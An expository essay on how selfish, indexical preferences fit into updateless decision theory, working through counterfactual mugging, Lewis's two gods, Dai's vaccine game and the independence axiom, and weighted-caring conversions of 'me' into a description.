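# Representing selfish preferences within updateless decision theory

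## What updateless choice is and what makes a preference selfish

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every observation it might make, and then follows that policy whatever it observes. The best policy has the highest expected utility under the agent's prior, the probabilities it held before making the observations. Wei Dai proposed the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. He framed it as a question about how to write an AI's decision algorithm, but the theory applies to any agent that chooses under uncertainty.

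A selfish preference gives extra weight to someone because that person is oneself. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai (2011) observed that each human apparently cares about himself more than about others, but he reached no settled view of what an updateless agent should do with such values. They pose a problem because the agent judges its policies before it has learned who, where or when it is, and at that point "oneself" does not refer to anybody.

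### Two recipes for choosing

In ordinary expected utility theory, an agent has a prior P over possible worlds w. When it observes o, it conditions on o by multiplying each world's prior probability by the probability of o in that world, then rescaling the results to sum to one. It uses these new probabilities to calculate the expected utility of each available act a, and chooses the act with the highest.

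Choose the act a that maximises Σ_w P(w | o) · U(w, a).

AlephNeil (2010) calls this "naive" decision theory in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* and gets UDT from it by deleting the conditioning step.

Choose the policy π that maximises Σ_w P(w) · U(w, π).

Here U(w, π) is the utility of what happens in world w if the agent's policy is π. When the agent observes o, it performs the act that π assigns to o. Observations therefore still make a difference to behaviour, since a policy can assign different acts to different observations. They make no difference to the weights on the worlds. (Both formulas assume that the agent has a utility function at all, which requires its preferences to obey certain conditions, the independence axiom among them.)

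McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the second recipe as an algorithm. Before any input arrives, the algorithm computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and stores the best one, f*. On receiving input X, it returns f*(X) without having to calculate an expected utility again.

Dai's first version chose acts one at a time. He soon found a fault in it, which LessWrong's wiki page *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025) illustrates with a small game. An agent sees how a coin has landed and picks either $10 or $20. The experimenters also simulate what it would have picked had the coin landed the other way, and they pay nothing if the two picks differ. An agent that chooses act by act may pick $10, because its prior may lead it to expect its counterpart to pick $10. An agent that compares complete policies picks $20, because picking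 $20 either way pays more than any other policy. The formula above is the repaired version.

For most everyday decisions, the two recipes give the same answer. If what the agent does on observing o changes nothing in the worlds where it does not observe o, those worlds add a fixed amount to the updateless sum, whatever act the policy assigns to o. The rest of the sum is the ordinary expected utility multiplied by P(o), a constant, so the same act maximizes both. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. An agent states a probability of red before each draw, and a logarithmic rule scores its answers. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders of drawing is to answer with the proportion of red balls left, which is also the answer a conditioning agent would give.

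The recipes lead to different choices when that supposition fails. AlephNeil describes two ways it can fail. The agent may be forgetful, and so face the same information more than once without knowing it. Or something in the world may respond to the agent's strategy for a situation, even if the agent never ends up in it.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example of the second kind comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a stock character in this literature who predicts people's choices and never lies, tosses a fair coin. It lands tails, and Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. You had no warning, and Omega will not come back.

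| Policy | Tails (1/2) | Heads (1/2) | Expected value by the prior | Value after seeing tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays. An agent that has conditioned on tails gives heads probability zero, so it compares losing $100 with losing nothing and keeps its money.

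Omega's predictions need only be slightly better than chance for this to work. Dai, who writes the case as a short computer program, notes only that paying must raise the chance of a favourable prediction by enough. With Nesov's stakes, if Omega predicts "pays" with probability p for people who pay and q for people who refuse, paying has the higher expected value under the prior whenever 5,000 × (p − q) exceeds 50, that is, whenever p exceeds q by more than one percentage point.

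Nesov makes the problem harder in a postscript. He suggests making the coin deterministic, so that it lands tails in practically every branch of reality and almost nobody ever collects the $10,000. The case for paying then rests entirely on how things looked before the agent knew about the coin.

The prior can also make refusing the better policy, as a comment under Nesov's post shows. Suppose a second being, No-mega, gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent's prior gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega, then on Nesov's stakes paying is the better policy only when 4,950 × (1 − p) is greater than 10,000 × p, which means p is below about 0.33. An updateless agent can't dismiss No-mega on the grounds that Omega has turned up, because its readiness to pay Omega loses it money in the worlds where Omega doesn't turn up. It has to say that No-mega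 was improbable to begin with. So the claim that "UDT pays the mugger" assumes a reasonable prior.

### Simple UDT

Benja Fallenstein (2014), in *SUDT*, strips the theory down to a model in which one can see every moving part. A decision problem in Simple UDT consists of:

- a set of possible worlds, with a prior probability for each;
- a set of situations in which the agent might have to decide, where a situation is everything the agent has to go on, memories included;
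- for each situation, the actions open to the agent there;
- a set of outcomes, which cover every feature of what happens that matters to the agent's final goals;
- a function that takes a world and a policy and returns an outcome;
- a utility function that takes an outcome and returns a number.

The last two together give U(w, π) in the formula. In Nesov's case there are two worlds, heads and tails, and one situation, in which Omega asks for the money, so there are two policies. In Fallenstein's version, Omega asks its question only if the coin lands heads, which has a probability of 1/1,000, and the result is either a very good future or the end of humanity. One policy secures the good future with probability 1/1,000 and the other with probability 999/1,000. Simple UDT picks the second, even though an agent facing the question knows that the coin landed heads and that this policy will end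 humanity.

Fallenstein remarks that, with the problem in this form, it is hard to see why anyone would choose otherwise. The formalism does not record which situations the agent experiences in which world. It maps a world and a policy directly to an outcome, without raising the question "which of these people am I?"

Fallenstein also considers a case with many people, in which a million rationalists are in separate rooms and Omega consults either all of them or one at random, depending on the coin. Simple UDT handles this case too, provided, as Fallenstein states, that they all have the same utility function. They do here, because they all want humanity to survive. If each mainly wanted to survive personally, there would be a million utility functions and no single sum to maximise.

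### Reflective consistency

An agent is reflectively consistent if it would not choose to replace its preferences or its way of deciding. Counterfactual mugging shows how an agent can be reflectively inconsistent. Before the toss, someone who conditions on the evidence wants to be a person who pays Omega, but after tails she refuses. If she knew of the offer in advance, she could sign a contract with a penalty for not paying, as Nesov suggests, and if she could rewrite her own decision procedure, she would do that instead. Causal and evidential decision theory, the two most common accounts of rational choice, are both reflectively inconsistent according to LessWrong's wiki page, at least if the agent gives no weight to the possibility that it is the simulation inside Omega's prediction.

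Selfish preferences can fail in the same way without a predictor. In an example from a comment under Dai's 2011 post, you are about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, an egoist expects to be either copy, so they prefer the two units. But the choosing copy is also an egoist and takes the one unit. The original egoist therefore has a purely egoistic reason to stop being an egoist before the copying starts.

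None of this makes selfishness a mistake. Reflective consistency only concerns whether an agent that could modify itself would leave its values unchanged. An agent can have good values that are unstable in this sense, and an agent that cares only about making paperclips can be reflectively consistent.

### Knowing everything except who one is

The underlying philosophical problem is older than UDT. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), David Lewis argued that the usual account of what people believe and want was incomplete. On that account, people believe and want propositions, which Lewis took to be sets of possible worlds. To believe that it is raining, for example, is to believe that the actual world is one where it is raining.

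He borrows one of his examples from the philosopher John Perry. An amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a great deal there, including a biography of Rudolf Lingens and a detailed description of the library. He learns more and more about the world, but he cannot learn from this reading alone that he is Lingens or that he is standing in aisle five on the sixth floor.

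Lingens might still work it out by finding that only one person in the world is looking at what he is looking at. Lewis rules this out with a second case. Two gods know exactly which world they inhabit, so they know every true proposition about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would know more than before, even though he would have learned no new proposition.

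The gods lack indexical information, which is information about who, where or when one is, beyond what the world is like. Philosophers usually represent it with centered worlds. A centered world is a possible world with one individual and one time in it marked. Only one world is compatible with everything the gods know, but two centered worlds are, one with the mark on each god. Philosophers still argue over whether a theory of belief needs centered worlds. UDT's concern is the more modest point that the mark carries information that the world without it does not.

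Lewis counts desire among the attitudes he is describing, and his story is easy to extend to it. Suppose each god wants better weather for himself. They agree about every detail of their world, and in the first person they would describe their desires in the same words. But a warm front over the coldest mountain would satisfy only one of them. Since neither knows which mountain is his, neither can say which forecast to hope for.

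### Selfish, selfless and altruistic agents

Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory I* (2011) defines three terms in ways that differ somewhat from everyday use. A selfish agent has preferences only about its own welfare, as a pure hedonist would. A selfless agent cares about the state of the world but not about anyone's welfare, including its own; Armstrong's sample motto is "Save the rainforests". An altruistic agent cares about everyone's welfare, including its own, and Armstrong divides altruists into those who add welfare up and those who average it. Selfless agents are not necessarily nice. The examples in his longer paper, *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011, revised 2017), include agents devoted to shareholder value and to increasing the number of paperclips. That paper renames selfless agents "non-indexical", which is a better term because what matters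 is that their preferences don't refer to the agent itself.

Armstrong's selfish agent is an extreme case. Someone who cares about everyone, but twice as much about herself, is also selfish in Dai's broader sense and raises the same difficulty for UDT.

The longer paper also gives a useful example, in which two nationalists from different countries both believe in "my country right or wrong". Their preferences are identical as worded, but opposed once "my country" is replaced with the name of each country. Armstrong calls these the pronoun form and the referent form of a preference. Non-indexical agents and altruists have the same preferences as their copies in both forms, while selfish copies agree only in the pronoun form. In the incubator case, a fair coin decides whether a machine creates one person or two people in identical rooms. If it creates two selfish people, both think "everything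 to me!", and each would want any gain to go to her own room.

Armstrong adds in a footnote that he thinks selfishness "is not a stable concept", because agents who can change their definition of it will have a motive to do so. The copying example above suggests why he might think this.

### Caring about Alice and caring about whoever I am

A woman called Alice who looks after her own interests might have either of two preferences, "I care about Alice, and I am Alice" or "I care about whoever I am". In normal life both lead to the same acts, but the acts differ if Alice loses her memory and then learns, on excellent evidence, that she is Beth. If she has the first preference, she keeps working for Alice's benefit, perhaps with some regret at not being her, whereas the second leads her to look after Beth instead.

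The first preference gives UDT no trouble. It is a world-determined utility function, which means its value depends only on the history of the whole world. To evaluate it, one finds Alice in the world and checks how well she does. A commenter under Dai's 2011 post suggested that selfishness might be this kind of concern for a particular individual, which a reflectively consistent agent could have without difficulty. Dai answered that this was not what he meant. Humans are not born with a description of themselves written into their brains, so whatever makes each of them favour himself must work in some other way. It seems to work more like a pointer. Another comment in the thread compares it to a file offset, a number stored on a computer that picks out one piece of data on that machine but different data if the number is moved to a machine with different files.

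An example shows what happens when we try to put the second preference into the formula. Alice and Beth wake in identical rooms in the same world, and neither knows her own name. Each has two buttons, and because they reason identically, they will press the same one. If they press the first, a machine pays Alice £10 and Beth nothing. If they press the second, it pays them £4 each.

| Preference | First button | Second button |
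|---|---|---|
| Care about Alice | 10 | 4 |
| Altruistic, adding up | 10 | 8 |
| Altruistic, averaging | 5 | 4 |
| Care about whoever I am, if I am Alice | 10 | 4 |
| Care about whoever I am, if I am Beth | 0 | 4 |

The first three rows assign one number to the world under each policy, so we can compute the updateless sum. Caring about whoever I am takes two rows, and no fact about the world determines which one to use. One could average them, on the grounds that each woman is as likely to be Alice as Beth. But this gives 5 and 4, the same numbers as the averaging altruist's, so it removes the special concern for oneself.

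Selfish preferences are difficult to represent because the function U takes whole worlds as input, and "I care about whoever I am" is not a preference about whole worlds.

A reader of Fallenstein's post proposed giving Simple UDT four outcomes instead of two: a good or bad future in which the agent is present, and a good or bad future in a world the agent does not inhabit. If the agent is indifferent between the last two, it refuses to sacrifice its own world for the other, and the argument for going along with Omega fails. Fallenstein replied that an agent's values are part of the decision problem, not part of the decision theory, and that an agent with those values should indeed refuse.

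The reply is right that once the agent knows the coin landed heads, one can write down a utility function that counts only what happens in the heads world, and Simple UDT will accept it. But the four outcomes are not outcomes in Fallenstein's sense. The same good future is one "I am there for" from inside the heads world and one "I do not inhabit" from inside the tails world, so a function that takes a world and a policy cannot return either label until someone specifies whom "I" refers to. The agent's counterpart in the tails world, who has the same feelings and describes them in the same words, would also write down a different utility function. Dai said in the same discussion that he was no longer sure UDT handles counterfactual mugging correctly, because UDT is "incompatible with selfishness".

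## Testing whether a preference can be stated over whole worlds

The UDT formula gives each possible world its own utility and adds these up, weighted by probability. Preferences fit this form only if they satisfy the independence axiom, one of the conditions behind expected utility theory. For any outcomes A, B and C and any probability p above zero, the axiom requires that an agent prefer A to B exactly when she prefers a gamble that gives A with probability p to one that gives B with probability p, where both gambles give C otherwise.

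A ≻ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C

The usual defence is that C happens only in worlds where neither A nor B happens. Since only one world is actual, C should not affect how A compares with B.

In *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), Dai argued that the axiom stops making sense when p is the probability of being at a particular location within a world. He wasn't writing about selfishness, but his argument shows how "me" disappears when an agent evaluates whole worlds, and it leads to a test of which preferences UDT can use unchanged.

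### Independence between worlds and within them

In another 2009 post, *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Dai put the axiom more informally, saying that your preferences about one possible world stay the same whatever you believe about the others. In the comments, he illustrated it with a coin toss and four boxes. The first box holds an apple and the second an orange, however the coin lands. The third holds an apple on heads and an orange on tails, and the fourth holds the reverse.

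Dai first thought that independence ruled out choosing a mixed box, then corrected himself. Independence only rules out preferring both mixed boxes to both plain ones. If you prefer "apple on heads, orange on tails" to "orange either way", you must prefer an apple to an orange on heads, because tails gives you an orange in both cases. Preferring "orange on heads, apple on tails" to "apple either way" requires the opposite preference on heads.

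The axiom doesn't restrict how things combine within a single world. A commenter offered a counterexample in which someone prefers a Nintendo if he gets a Nintendo game, and a PlayStation if he gets a PlayStation game. Dai replied that this isn't a violation, because the console and the game are in the same world. The example only shows that one can't assign each purchase its own utility and add them up.

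Two copies of a person in adjacent rooms exist together, so what happens to one can affect the value of what happens to the other, just as having a console affects the value of having a game for it.

### When the probability is about where one is

Suppose a world contains two copies of you, and p is the probability that you are the one in Room 1. To use the axiom, we have to decide what A, B and C describe.

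They might describe local consequences, meaning what your choice brings about where you are. Dai saw two ways this could fail. The locations may interact physically, so that what you achieve in Room 1 depends on what your copy does in Room 2, and "the consequences of a choice at a location" has no definite meaning. Or they may interact in your preferences, because you care about how the two results combine. Then the consequences at each location are definite but have no definite utility on their own. Either way, you can't work out a utility for each location separately and take the average.

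Alternatively, A, B and C could describe global consequences, meaning everything that happens in the world. But then "A with probability p, C otherwise" would give one world two different histories, which Dai called nonsensical. If we instead list what each choice does to the entire world, the list is the same whichever room you are in, so the probability of being in Room 1 is irrelevant.

Dai concluded that the "probability of being at a location" would need to get its meaning from its use in some extended decision theory. He thought that until someone supplied one, it was not completely clear what arguments over such probabilities were about. His examples included the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss decides whether someone wakes once or twice, with no memory of the earlier waking.

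### The vaccine game

Dai added an example after a reader complained that there was none. Someone copies you in your sleep, and both of you wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives you vaccine A if you are the original and vaccine B if you are the clone. You want at least one of you to have an effective vaccine, so you press C.

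Dai didn't specify how likely the vaccines are to work. Suppose that exactly one works and that each is equally likely to be the one. The copies reason identically, so they press the same button.

| Button | Original gets | Clone gets | Chance that at least one is immune | Chance that you are immune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Vaccine A | Vaccine A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | Vaccine B | Vaccine B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
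| C | Vaccine A | Vaccine B | 1 | 1/2 |

From your perspective, button C gives you an equal chance of getting vaccine A or vaccine B. Whatever utilities you assign to "I get vaccine A" and "I get vaccine B", the expected utility of button C is halfway between them, so it can't be higher than both. Yet button C always achieves your goal, while the other two buttons achieve it half the time.

In the comments, Dai derived the conflict from the axiom itself. He put vaccine A in the place of the outcome C, and then vaccine B. Since the comparison between A and B is the same in both versions, the two remaining comparisons must agree:

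pA + (1 − p)A ≻ pB + (1 − p)A if and only if pA + (1 − p)B ≻ pB + (1 − p)B

Here p is the probability of being the original. The left side requires "both get A" to be better than "the original gets B and the clone gets A", which is false. The right side requires "the original gets A and the clone gets B" to be better than "both get B", which is true.

This is the fruit example again, with original and clone in place of heads and tails. But preferring both mixed ways of distributing the vaccines makes sense because both copies exist, whereas preferring both mixed boxes doesn't, because you will eat only one piece of fruit.

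A commenter objected that the derivation assumes you prefer vaccine A to vaccine B, a preference Dai himself had called meaningless. But the conflict arises whether or not you have that preference. If you do, the axiom implies that "both get A" should rank above one of the mixed results, but it doesn't. If you don't, the axiom implies that the other mixed result should not rank above "both get B", but it does. The commenter still has a point, because "I get vaccine A" may be the wrong kind of thing to apply the axiom to.

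If you are selfish and care only about your own immunity, as in the last column of the table, getting vaccine A has a definite value to you whatever your copy gets. You are indifferent between the buttons and violate nothing. The same is true if you want as many immune copies as possible, since the expected number is one whichever button you press. The conflict arises only for goals whose value isn't a sum across locations, such as wanting at least one survivor.

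### Is the axiom false or misapplied?

The vaccine game is a case of interaction in preferences. A commenter on Dai's 2009 post gave a cleaner example for physical interaction, and thought that the axiom still holds there.

You enter a room with two buttons. Button X pays $100 with probability p each time you press it. Button Y pays $150 with probability p, but never pays more than once. You press one of them, the experimenters erase your memory, and you go in again. You can't tell the visits apart, so unless you have a source of randomness, you press the same button both times. The expected winnings are:

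- for X, 2p × $100;
- for Y, (1 − (1 − p)²) × $150 = (2p − p²) × $150.

Button Y is better when p is below 2/3, and button X is better when p is above it. If p is 1/2, X is worth $100 and Y is worth $112.50. If p is 0.9, X is worth $180 and Y is worth $148.50.

This looks like a violation of independence, but it isn't one once we describe the gamble correctly. You prefer $150 to $100, so independence requires you to prefer a chance p of winning $150 to the same chance of winning $100, however large p is. The commenter answers that pressing Y gives you a chance of only q × p of winning $150, where q is the probability that the money is still there. Because you are equally likely to be on either visit, q = 1 − p/2.

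That is right, but q depends on what you do on the other visit. It is 1 − p/2 if you also press Y there and 1 if you press X. So you can't say what pressing Y achieves on one visit without knowing what you do on the other, which is what Dai meant by saying that the consequences of a choice at a location are ill-defined. The commenter saves the axiom by applying it to gambles that already assume a complete policy.

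A follow-up comment keeps the buttons and prizes but replaces the amnesiac with two people who share all the winnings and can agree on a plan. One can press X and the other Y, a policy unavailable to the amnesiac, who can't tell the visits apart. This policy is worth $250p, so it always beats both pressing X, and it beats both pressing Y when p is above 1/3.

### The charge of bad bookkeeping

Other readers thought Dai had created the problem by describing the outcomes badly. One argued that if possible states interact, you aren't representing them correctly. Being at a different location is a different state, so you should compute a utility for each state as usual. On this view, a description of the world that doesn't say where you are is incomplete.

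Somebody replied that this was "a refusal to answer", because uncertainty about one's location can be real. If a person's mind ran as software, someone could give it perfect amnesia, and it would not know which copy it was, no matter how much it knew about the world. Lewis's two gods are in the same position. The bookkeeping proposal works if the states are centered worlds, meaning worlds with one individual marked, but then it no longer describes preferences over worlds.

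In 2024 a commenter made a stronger version of the objection, comparing the vaccine game to a standard puzzle about a mother with one car to give away. She is indifferent between giving it to her son and to her daughter, but would rather toss a coin to decide than do either. She doesn't violate independence if "my son gets it after a fair toss" and "my son gets it" are different outcomes. Likewise, the outcome of pressing button C is "I get one vaccine and my copy gets the other", which no gamble between "we both get A" and "we both get B" can produce.

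Dai largely agreed. Under evidential decision theory, pressing C is strong evidence that your copy presses C too, so the outcome of pressing it includes both vaccines. He guessed that in 2009 he had uncritically assumed causal decision theory, which considers only what your own choice causes. Under that theory, pressing C just gives you an even chance of either vaccine. If his guess was right, the vaccine game was more an argument against causal decision theory than against independence. He thought the argument from physical interaction might still work.

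It isn't clear that causal decision theory gets the game wrong either. The commenter suspected that a causal agent would also favour C, and both of them found the question confusing, but it can be answered with the numbers above. Suppose a causal agent thinks its copy will press C with probability c, and otherwise is equally likely to press A or B. If the agent presses A or B, the chance that at least one of the two is immune is 3/4. If it presses C, the chance is 3/4 + c/4. So it should press C if it thinks there is any chance that its copy will.

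The vaccine game is therefore a counterexample to the independence axiom only if outcomes describe just what happens to you. An agent who wants at least one survivor has to include both rooms in the outcome, and then she can satisfy the axiom.

### Evaluating whole strategies

Another commenter rewrote the vaccine game as an experiment in game theory. Two people in separate rooms each have buttons marked "1", "2" and "my room number". Neither knows her room number, but both know that the numbers differ. If the buttons they press correspond to different numbers, both get $100. The commenter asked what was so interesting about this.

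Dai replied that the paradox had disappeared because game theory allows for interaction between players, but he asked what the probability of being in Room 1 means if the solution never uses it. Somebody suggested that it had cancelled out in this example, and that in general the probability of being at a location corresponds to the frequency of a type in evolutionary game theory, with utility corresponding to fitness. Dai asked for a solution to Sleeping Beauty in those terms, but the only answer he got was that the problem was easy once someone specified the monetary rewards, so the suggestion remained undeveloped.

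Vladimir Nesov proposed evaluating entire strategies instead of individual actions. An agent finds the best strategy and then carries out her part of it. If she doesn't know where she is, she has fewer strategies to choose from, because she has to do the same thing in situations she can't tell apart. The amnesia game is an example of this limit.

A later comment in the thread makes the difference between the two approaches precise. Two players each choose one of three buttons. We can assign a value to each of the nine possible pairs of choices, or to each player's three choices separately, which gives six values, and add the two that apply. We can easily define the probability of being the first player as her three entries' share of the total weight if we use six values, but it has no obvious meaning if we use nine, because every entry then involves both players.

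Six values are not enough for the vaccine game. Let f be the value of what the original presses and g the value of what the clone presses. If one presses A and the other B, success is certain, so f(A) + g(B) = 1 and f(B) + g(A) = 1. These four terms add up to 2. If both press A, or both press B, the chance of success is 1/2, so f(A) + g(A) = 1/2 and f(B) + g(B) = 1/2. The same four terms then add up to 1, a contradiction.

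UDT does the equivalent of using all nine values. The number U(w, π) depends on everything that policy π leads to in world w, including all the copies and how they interact. UDT's formula thus doesn't require independence between locations, only between worlds. (Nesov considered even that an approximation, since he thought that agents in different possible worlds could trade with each other.)

### Where "me" drops out

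A purely selfish person doesn't need this machinery to handle the other copy's vaccine, because "I get £10" is worth the same to her whatever happens next door. If the rooms don't interact physically, she can value each location separately and average the values, weighting each by the probability that she is there. But this requires a utility function that distinguishes being in one room from being in the other. We can write it as V(w, i, π), the value to person i of what happens in world w under policy π. Here i is the mark in a centered world.

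UDT's utility function U(w, π) has no argument i. Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) makes this point when it says that UDT "solves" (Dai's quotation marks) the problem that indexical values are not reflectively consistent by implicitly assuming that the agent has none. The assumption is in the utility function's "type signature", which specifies the kinds of input a function accepts and the kind of output it returns. Dai added that humans do seem to have indexical values, and listed what to do about them as an open problem.

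In his 2024 comments on the vaccine game, he explained that he had removed all indexicals from UDT because he found them too hard to think about. That "seemed great for a while", until it occurred to him that humans plausibly have indexical values, which may not be easy to translate into other terms.

A UDT agent can refer to herself by her source code, which, as Dai points out, is a string of symbols and not an indexical. The code also doesn't distinguish between her copies, since they all run it. *Another attempt to explain UDT* expresses the resulting attitude as "You're all your copies at once." An agent with this attitude can easily coordinate with her copies in the vaccine game, but she can't favour one of them for being herself.

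To test whether UDT can use a preference as it stands, we can hold the world and the policy fixed and change only which of the people the agent might be counts as "me". If the value changes, the preference is not over whole worlds, so UDT can't use it without changes.

"Save the rainforests" and "make Alice rich" pass the test, while "make me rich" and "count everyone, but count me double" fail. "At least one of us should have an effective vaccine" passes because the original and the clone mean the same two people by "us". It would fail if the agent might also be a bystander, for whom "us" would mean a different group. So you can't reliably tell whether a preference passes from its wording or from how altruistic it is.

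A preference can pass the test without treating all copies equally. Dai has noted that a UDT agent can value some copies more than others, provided that the difference is fixed from the start and doesn't change with what the agent observes.

In a reply to Dai's 2023 post, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy described agents in her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, who care only about their own observations. When several copies of such an agent exist, they all value one another symmetrically, so Kosoy doesn't regard these agents as truly indexical, though they sound selfish. She doesn't think this makes them a bad model of human values. She argued that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about your copies, so someone who doesn't is irrational, much like someone whose present and future selves disagree about when to have a reward. This is a good argument for a person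 who hasn't yet been copied, but it is weaker for a copy who already knows which one she is, never made the commitment and would lose by acting as if she had.

### The general form of a conversion

In a 2011 comment on Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, Dai described three ways to deal with selfish preferences. They may not be legitimate preferences, in which case we should discard them. If they are legitimate, we could convert them into preferences without indexicals or find a decision theory that handles them directly. He didn't know how to do either, but he noted that UDT can't handle them "without prior conversion".

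For example, he converts "Give me that chocolate bar" into "Give that chocolate bar to X", where X is a detailed description of his body. This agrees with Dai's claim in *Where do selfish values come from?* that an agent with a fixed world-determined utility function, like UDT's, can be selfish if that function contains a detailed enough description of the agent from the moment of its creation.

Most proposals for converting a selfish preference fit a common pattern, which we can write as follows. (The notation is introduced here for convenience and is not Dai's.)

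U(w, π) = Σ_i c_i(w) · u_i(w, π)

The sum runs over the persons i in world w. The term u_i(w, π) is how well person i does in that world under policy π, and the caring weight c_i(w) is how much that person's welfare counts in the converted utility function. The weight can depend on who the person is and what the world is like, but not on which person is asking.

For the world that contains only Alice and Beth, some possible weights are:

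| Preference | Alice's weight | Beth's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic, adding up | 1 | 1 |
| Altruistic, averaging | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Care only about Alice | 1 | 0 |
| Care about both, but twice as much about Alice | 2 | 1 |
| Care only about whoever I am | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 |

As before, every row except the last defines a utility function over worlds, but these functions can lead to different choices. In the earlier example, one button paid Alice £10 and the other paid Alice and Beth £4 each. If Alice has weight a and Beth has weight b, the buttons are worth 10a and 4a + 4b, so the first is better exactly when a is more than two-thirds of b.

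Not every preference that UDT can use is a weighted sum of how well each person does. Wanting at least one survivor, for example, is a preference about whole worlds but isn't such a sum. In the vaccine game, if u_i is 1 when a copy is immune and 0 when it isn't, and each copy has the same weight whichever vaccine works, all three buttons have the same expected value. This limitation hardly matters for selfish preferences, since they are about how well particular people do.

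Putting the converted function into UDT's formula gives Σ_w P(w) Σ_i c_i(w) · u_i(w, π). Each person's welfare is multiplied by P(w) · c_i(w), and the probabilities and weights affect the agent's choices only through this product. If we halve a world's probability relative to the other worlds and double the weight of everyone in it, the agent makes the same choices. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* reports a similar general observation by Nesov, that one can represent the same preferences with differently mixed functions, until it is no longer clear which represents beliefs and which represents values.

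We can set c_i(w) equal to the probability of being person i, given that w is the actual world. The formula is then the same as the selfish person's calculation with location probabilities. Dai's 2009 argument made those probabilities unnecessary, but this formula brings them back as part of the agent's values. In 2023, Dai listed this among his doubts about UDT. The theory treats rival ways of reasoning about who one might be as different preferences, which seems to avoid the old dispute about probabilities. But he asked whether that is right and, if so, where the preferences are supposed to come from.

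## Describing the person the agent is to care about

The most direct conversion replaces "me" with a description, then gives a caring weight of 1 to whoever fits it and 0 to everyone else. *Where do selfish values come from?* lists this as one of three possible designs for a selfish agent: a utility function that depends only on the agent's own perceptions, a fixed utility function over worlds with a detailed description of the agent built in, and a utility function over worlds that changes as the agent makes observations. UDT can use the built-in description without any change to the theory. If D(i, w) is 1 when person i fits the description in world w and 0 when she doesn't, the utility function is:

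U(w, π) = Σ_i D(i, w) · u_i(w, π)

Dai converts "Give me that chocolate bar" into "Give that chocolate bar to X" in this way. The new sentence passes the test for preferences over whole worlds, at least for the recipient, because D doesn't depend on who is asking. The conversion is still incomplete because "that chocolate bar" depends on who is pointing and when, so the bar needs a description too, perhaps "the bar on the table in front of X at noon on 1 May". Describing the person is the hard part, since most of the other indexical words can then be defined by their relation to X.

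### Why a fixed description is stable

An agent with this utility function always ranks policies by the same prior and the same U. Nothing it observes can make it regret a plan it endorsed earlier, so it has no reason of its own to change its values.

In the earlier copying example, the egoist chose between one unit of pleasure for the choosing copy and two for the other, and its choice changed after the copying. Suppose instead that the agent has a built-in description that fits both copies, and that the agent adds up their pleasure. Then it prefers the two units before the copying, and so does the copy that chooses. If the description fits only the original body, and that body is the one that chooses, the agent prefers the one unit at both times, so its preference stays the same under either description.

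The agent also pays in counterfactual mugging, provided that X exists on heads as well and gets the money there. We can check how much depends on this proviso by giving the person who would receive the $10,000 on heads a weight of h, while X on tails has a weight of 1. Paying then has an expected value of:

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × h × $10,000 = 5,000h − 50

With Nesov's stakes, this is positive whenever h is greater than 0.01, so the agent only has to care about the recipient more than a hundredth as much as it cares about X on tails.

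With an all-or-nothing description, though, h can easily be zero. Suppose Omega tossed its coin a year before X was born, and that on heads X's parents had a different child, who grew up in the same house and would receive the money. Nobody fits the description on heads, so paying is worth −$50 and the agent refuses. It would also have refused before it knew how the coin had landed. This agent is reflectively consistent and still refuses, so refusal alone doesn't show that an agent's values are unstable.

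### Nobody is born with a description

Dai's point that humans aren't born with a description of themselves concerns only how their selfishness began. He left open that humans may have started with one of the other designs and since modified themselves into agents of this kind.

A reader asked why humans couldn't be born with a description of themselves, since common sense suggests that people can tell themselves from others at a very low, instinctive level. Someone replied that this instinctive knowledge isn't a detailed description but is enough to point to one. The details are in a person's past brain states, and she can get at them through her memories and accounts of her past behavior.

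Two other comments tried to explain how self-concern could develop without a description. In one, which drew on developmental psychology, an infant first forms the concept of a person, a being with a body and a mind, and applies it both to itself and to others. It then learns concern for itself and for others at different rates, depending on how strongly it tends to feel what it sees other people feeling. In most humans this tendency is incomplete, so they end up at least somewhat selfish.

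The other comment imagined a population of agents with random rules for helping or harming one another's chances of survival. After a few generations, the survivors are mostly agents that put all their effort into their own survival. There may also be a few small groups whose members help each other, but these tend to break up when a member dies or when the agents can't be sure whom they are helping. The commenter concluded that a preference with "an index pointing to myself" can arise from preferences without one. Dai answered that he had already assumed evolution made people selfish, and that he wanted to know how selfishness works as a decision procedure.

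The two accounts bear on his question because neither requires anything in the newborn that is specific to one individual. The same mechanism in every infant leads each one to favour a different person. This counts heavily against the built-in description as a theory of human psychology, but an adult could still write a description of herself, or an engineer could put one into a machine.

### Descriptions that fit too many people or too few

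One reader of Dai's post thought he might already be partly this kind of agent. He said his definition of himself excluded most humans but was vague enough to include many people who had independently become similar enough to him.

An agent with a loose definition like this isn't selfish, because he will treat those strangers as he treats himself. If X and one stranger both fit the definition and have a weight of 1, the agent will give up $100 of X's money whenever this gets the stranger $101.

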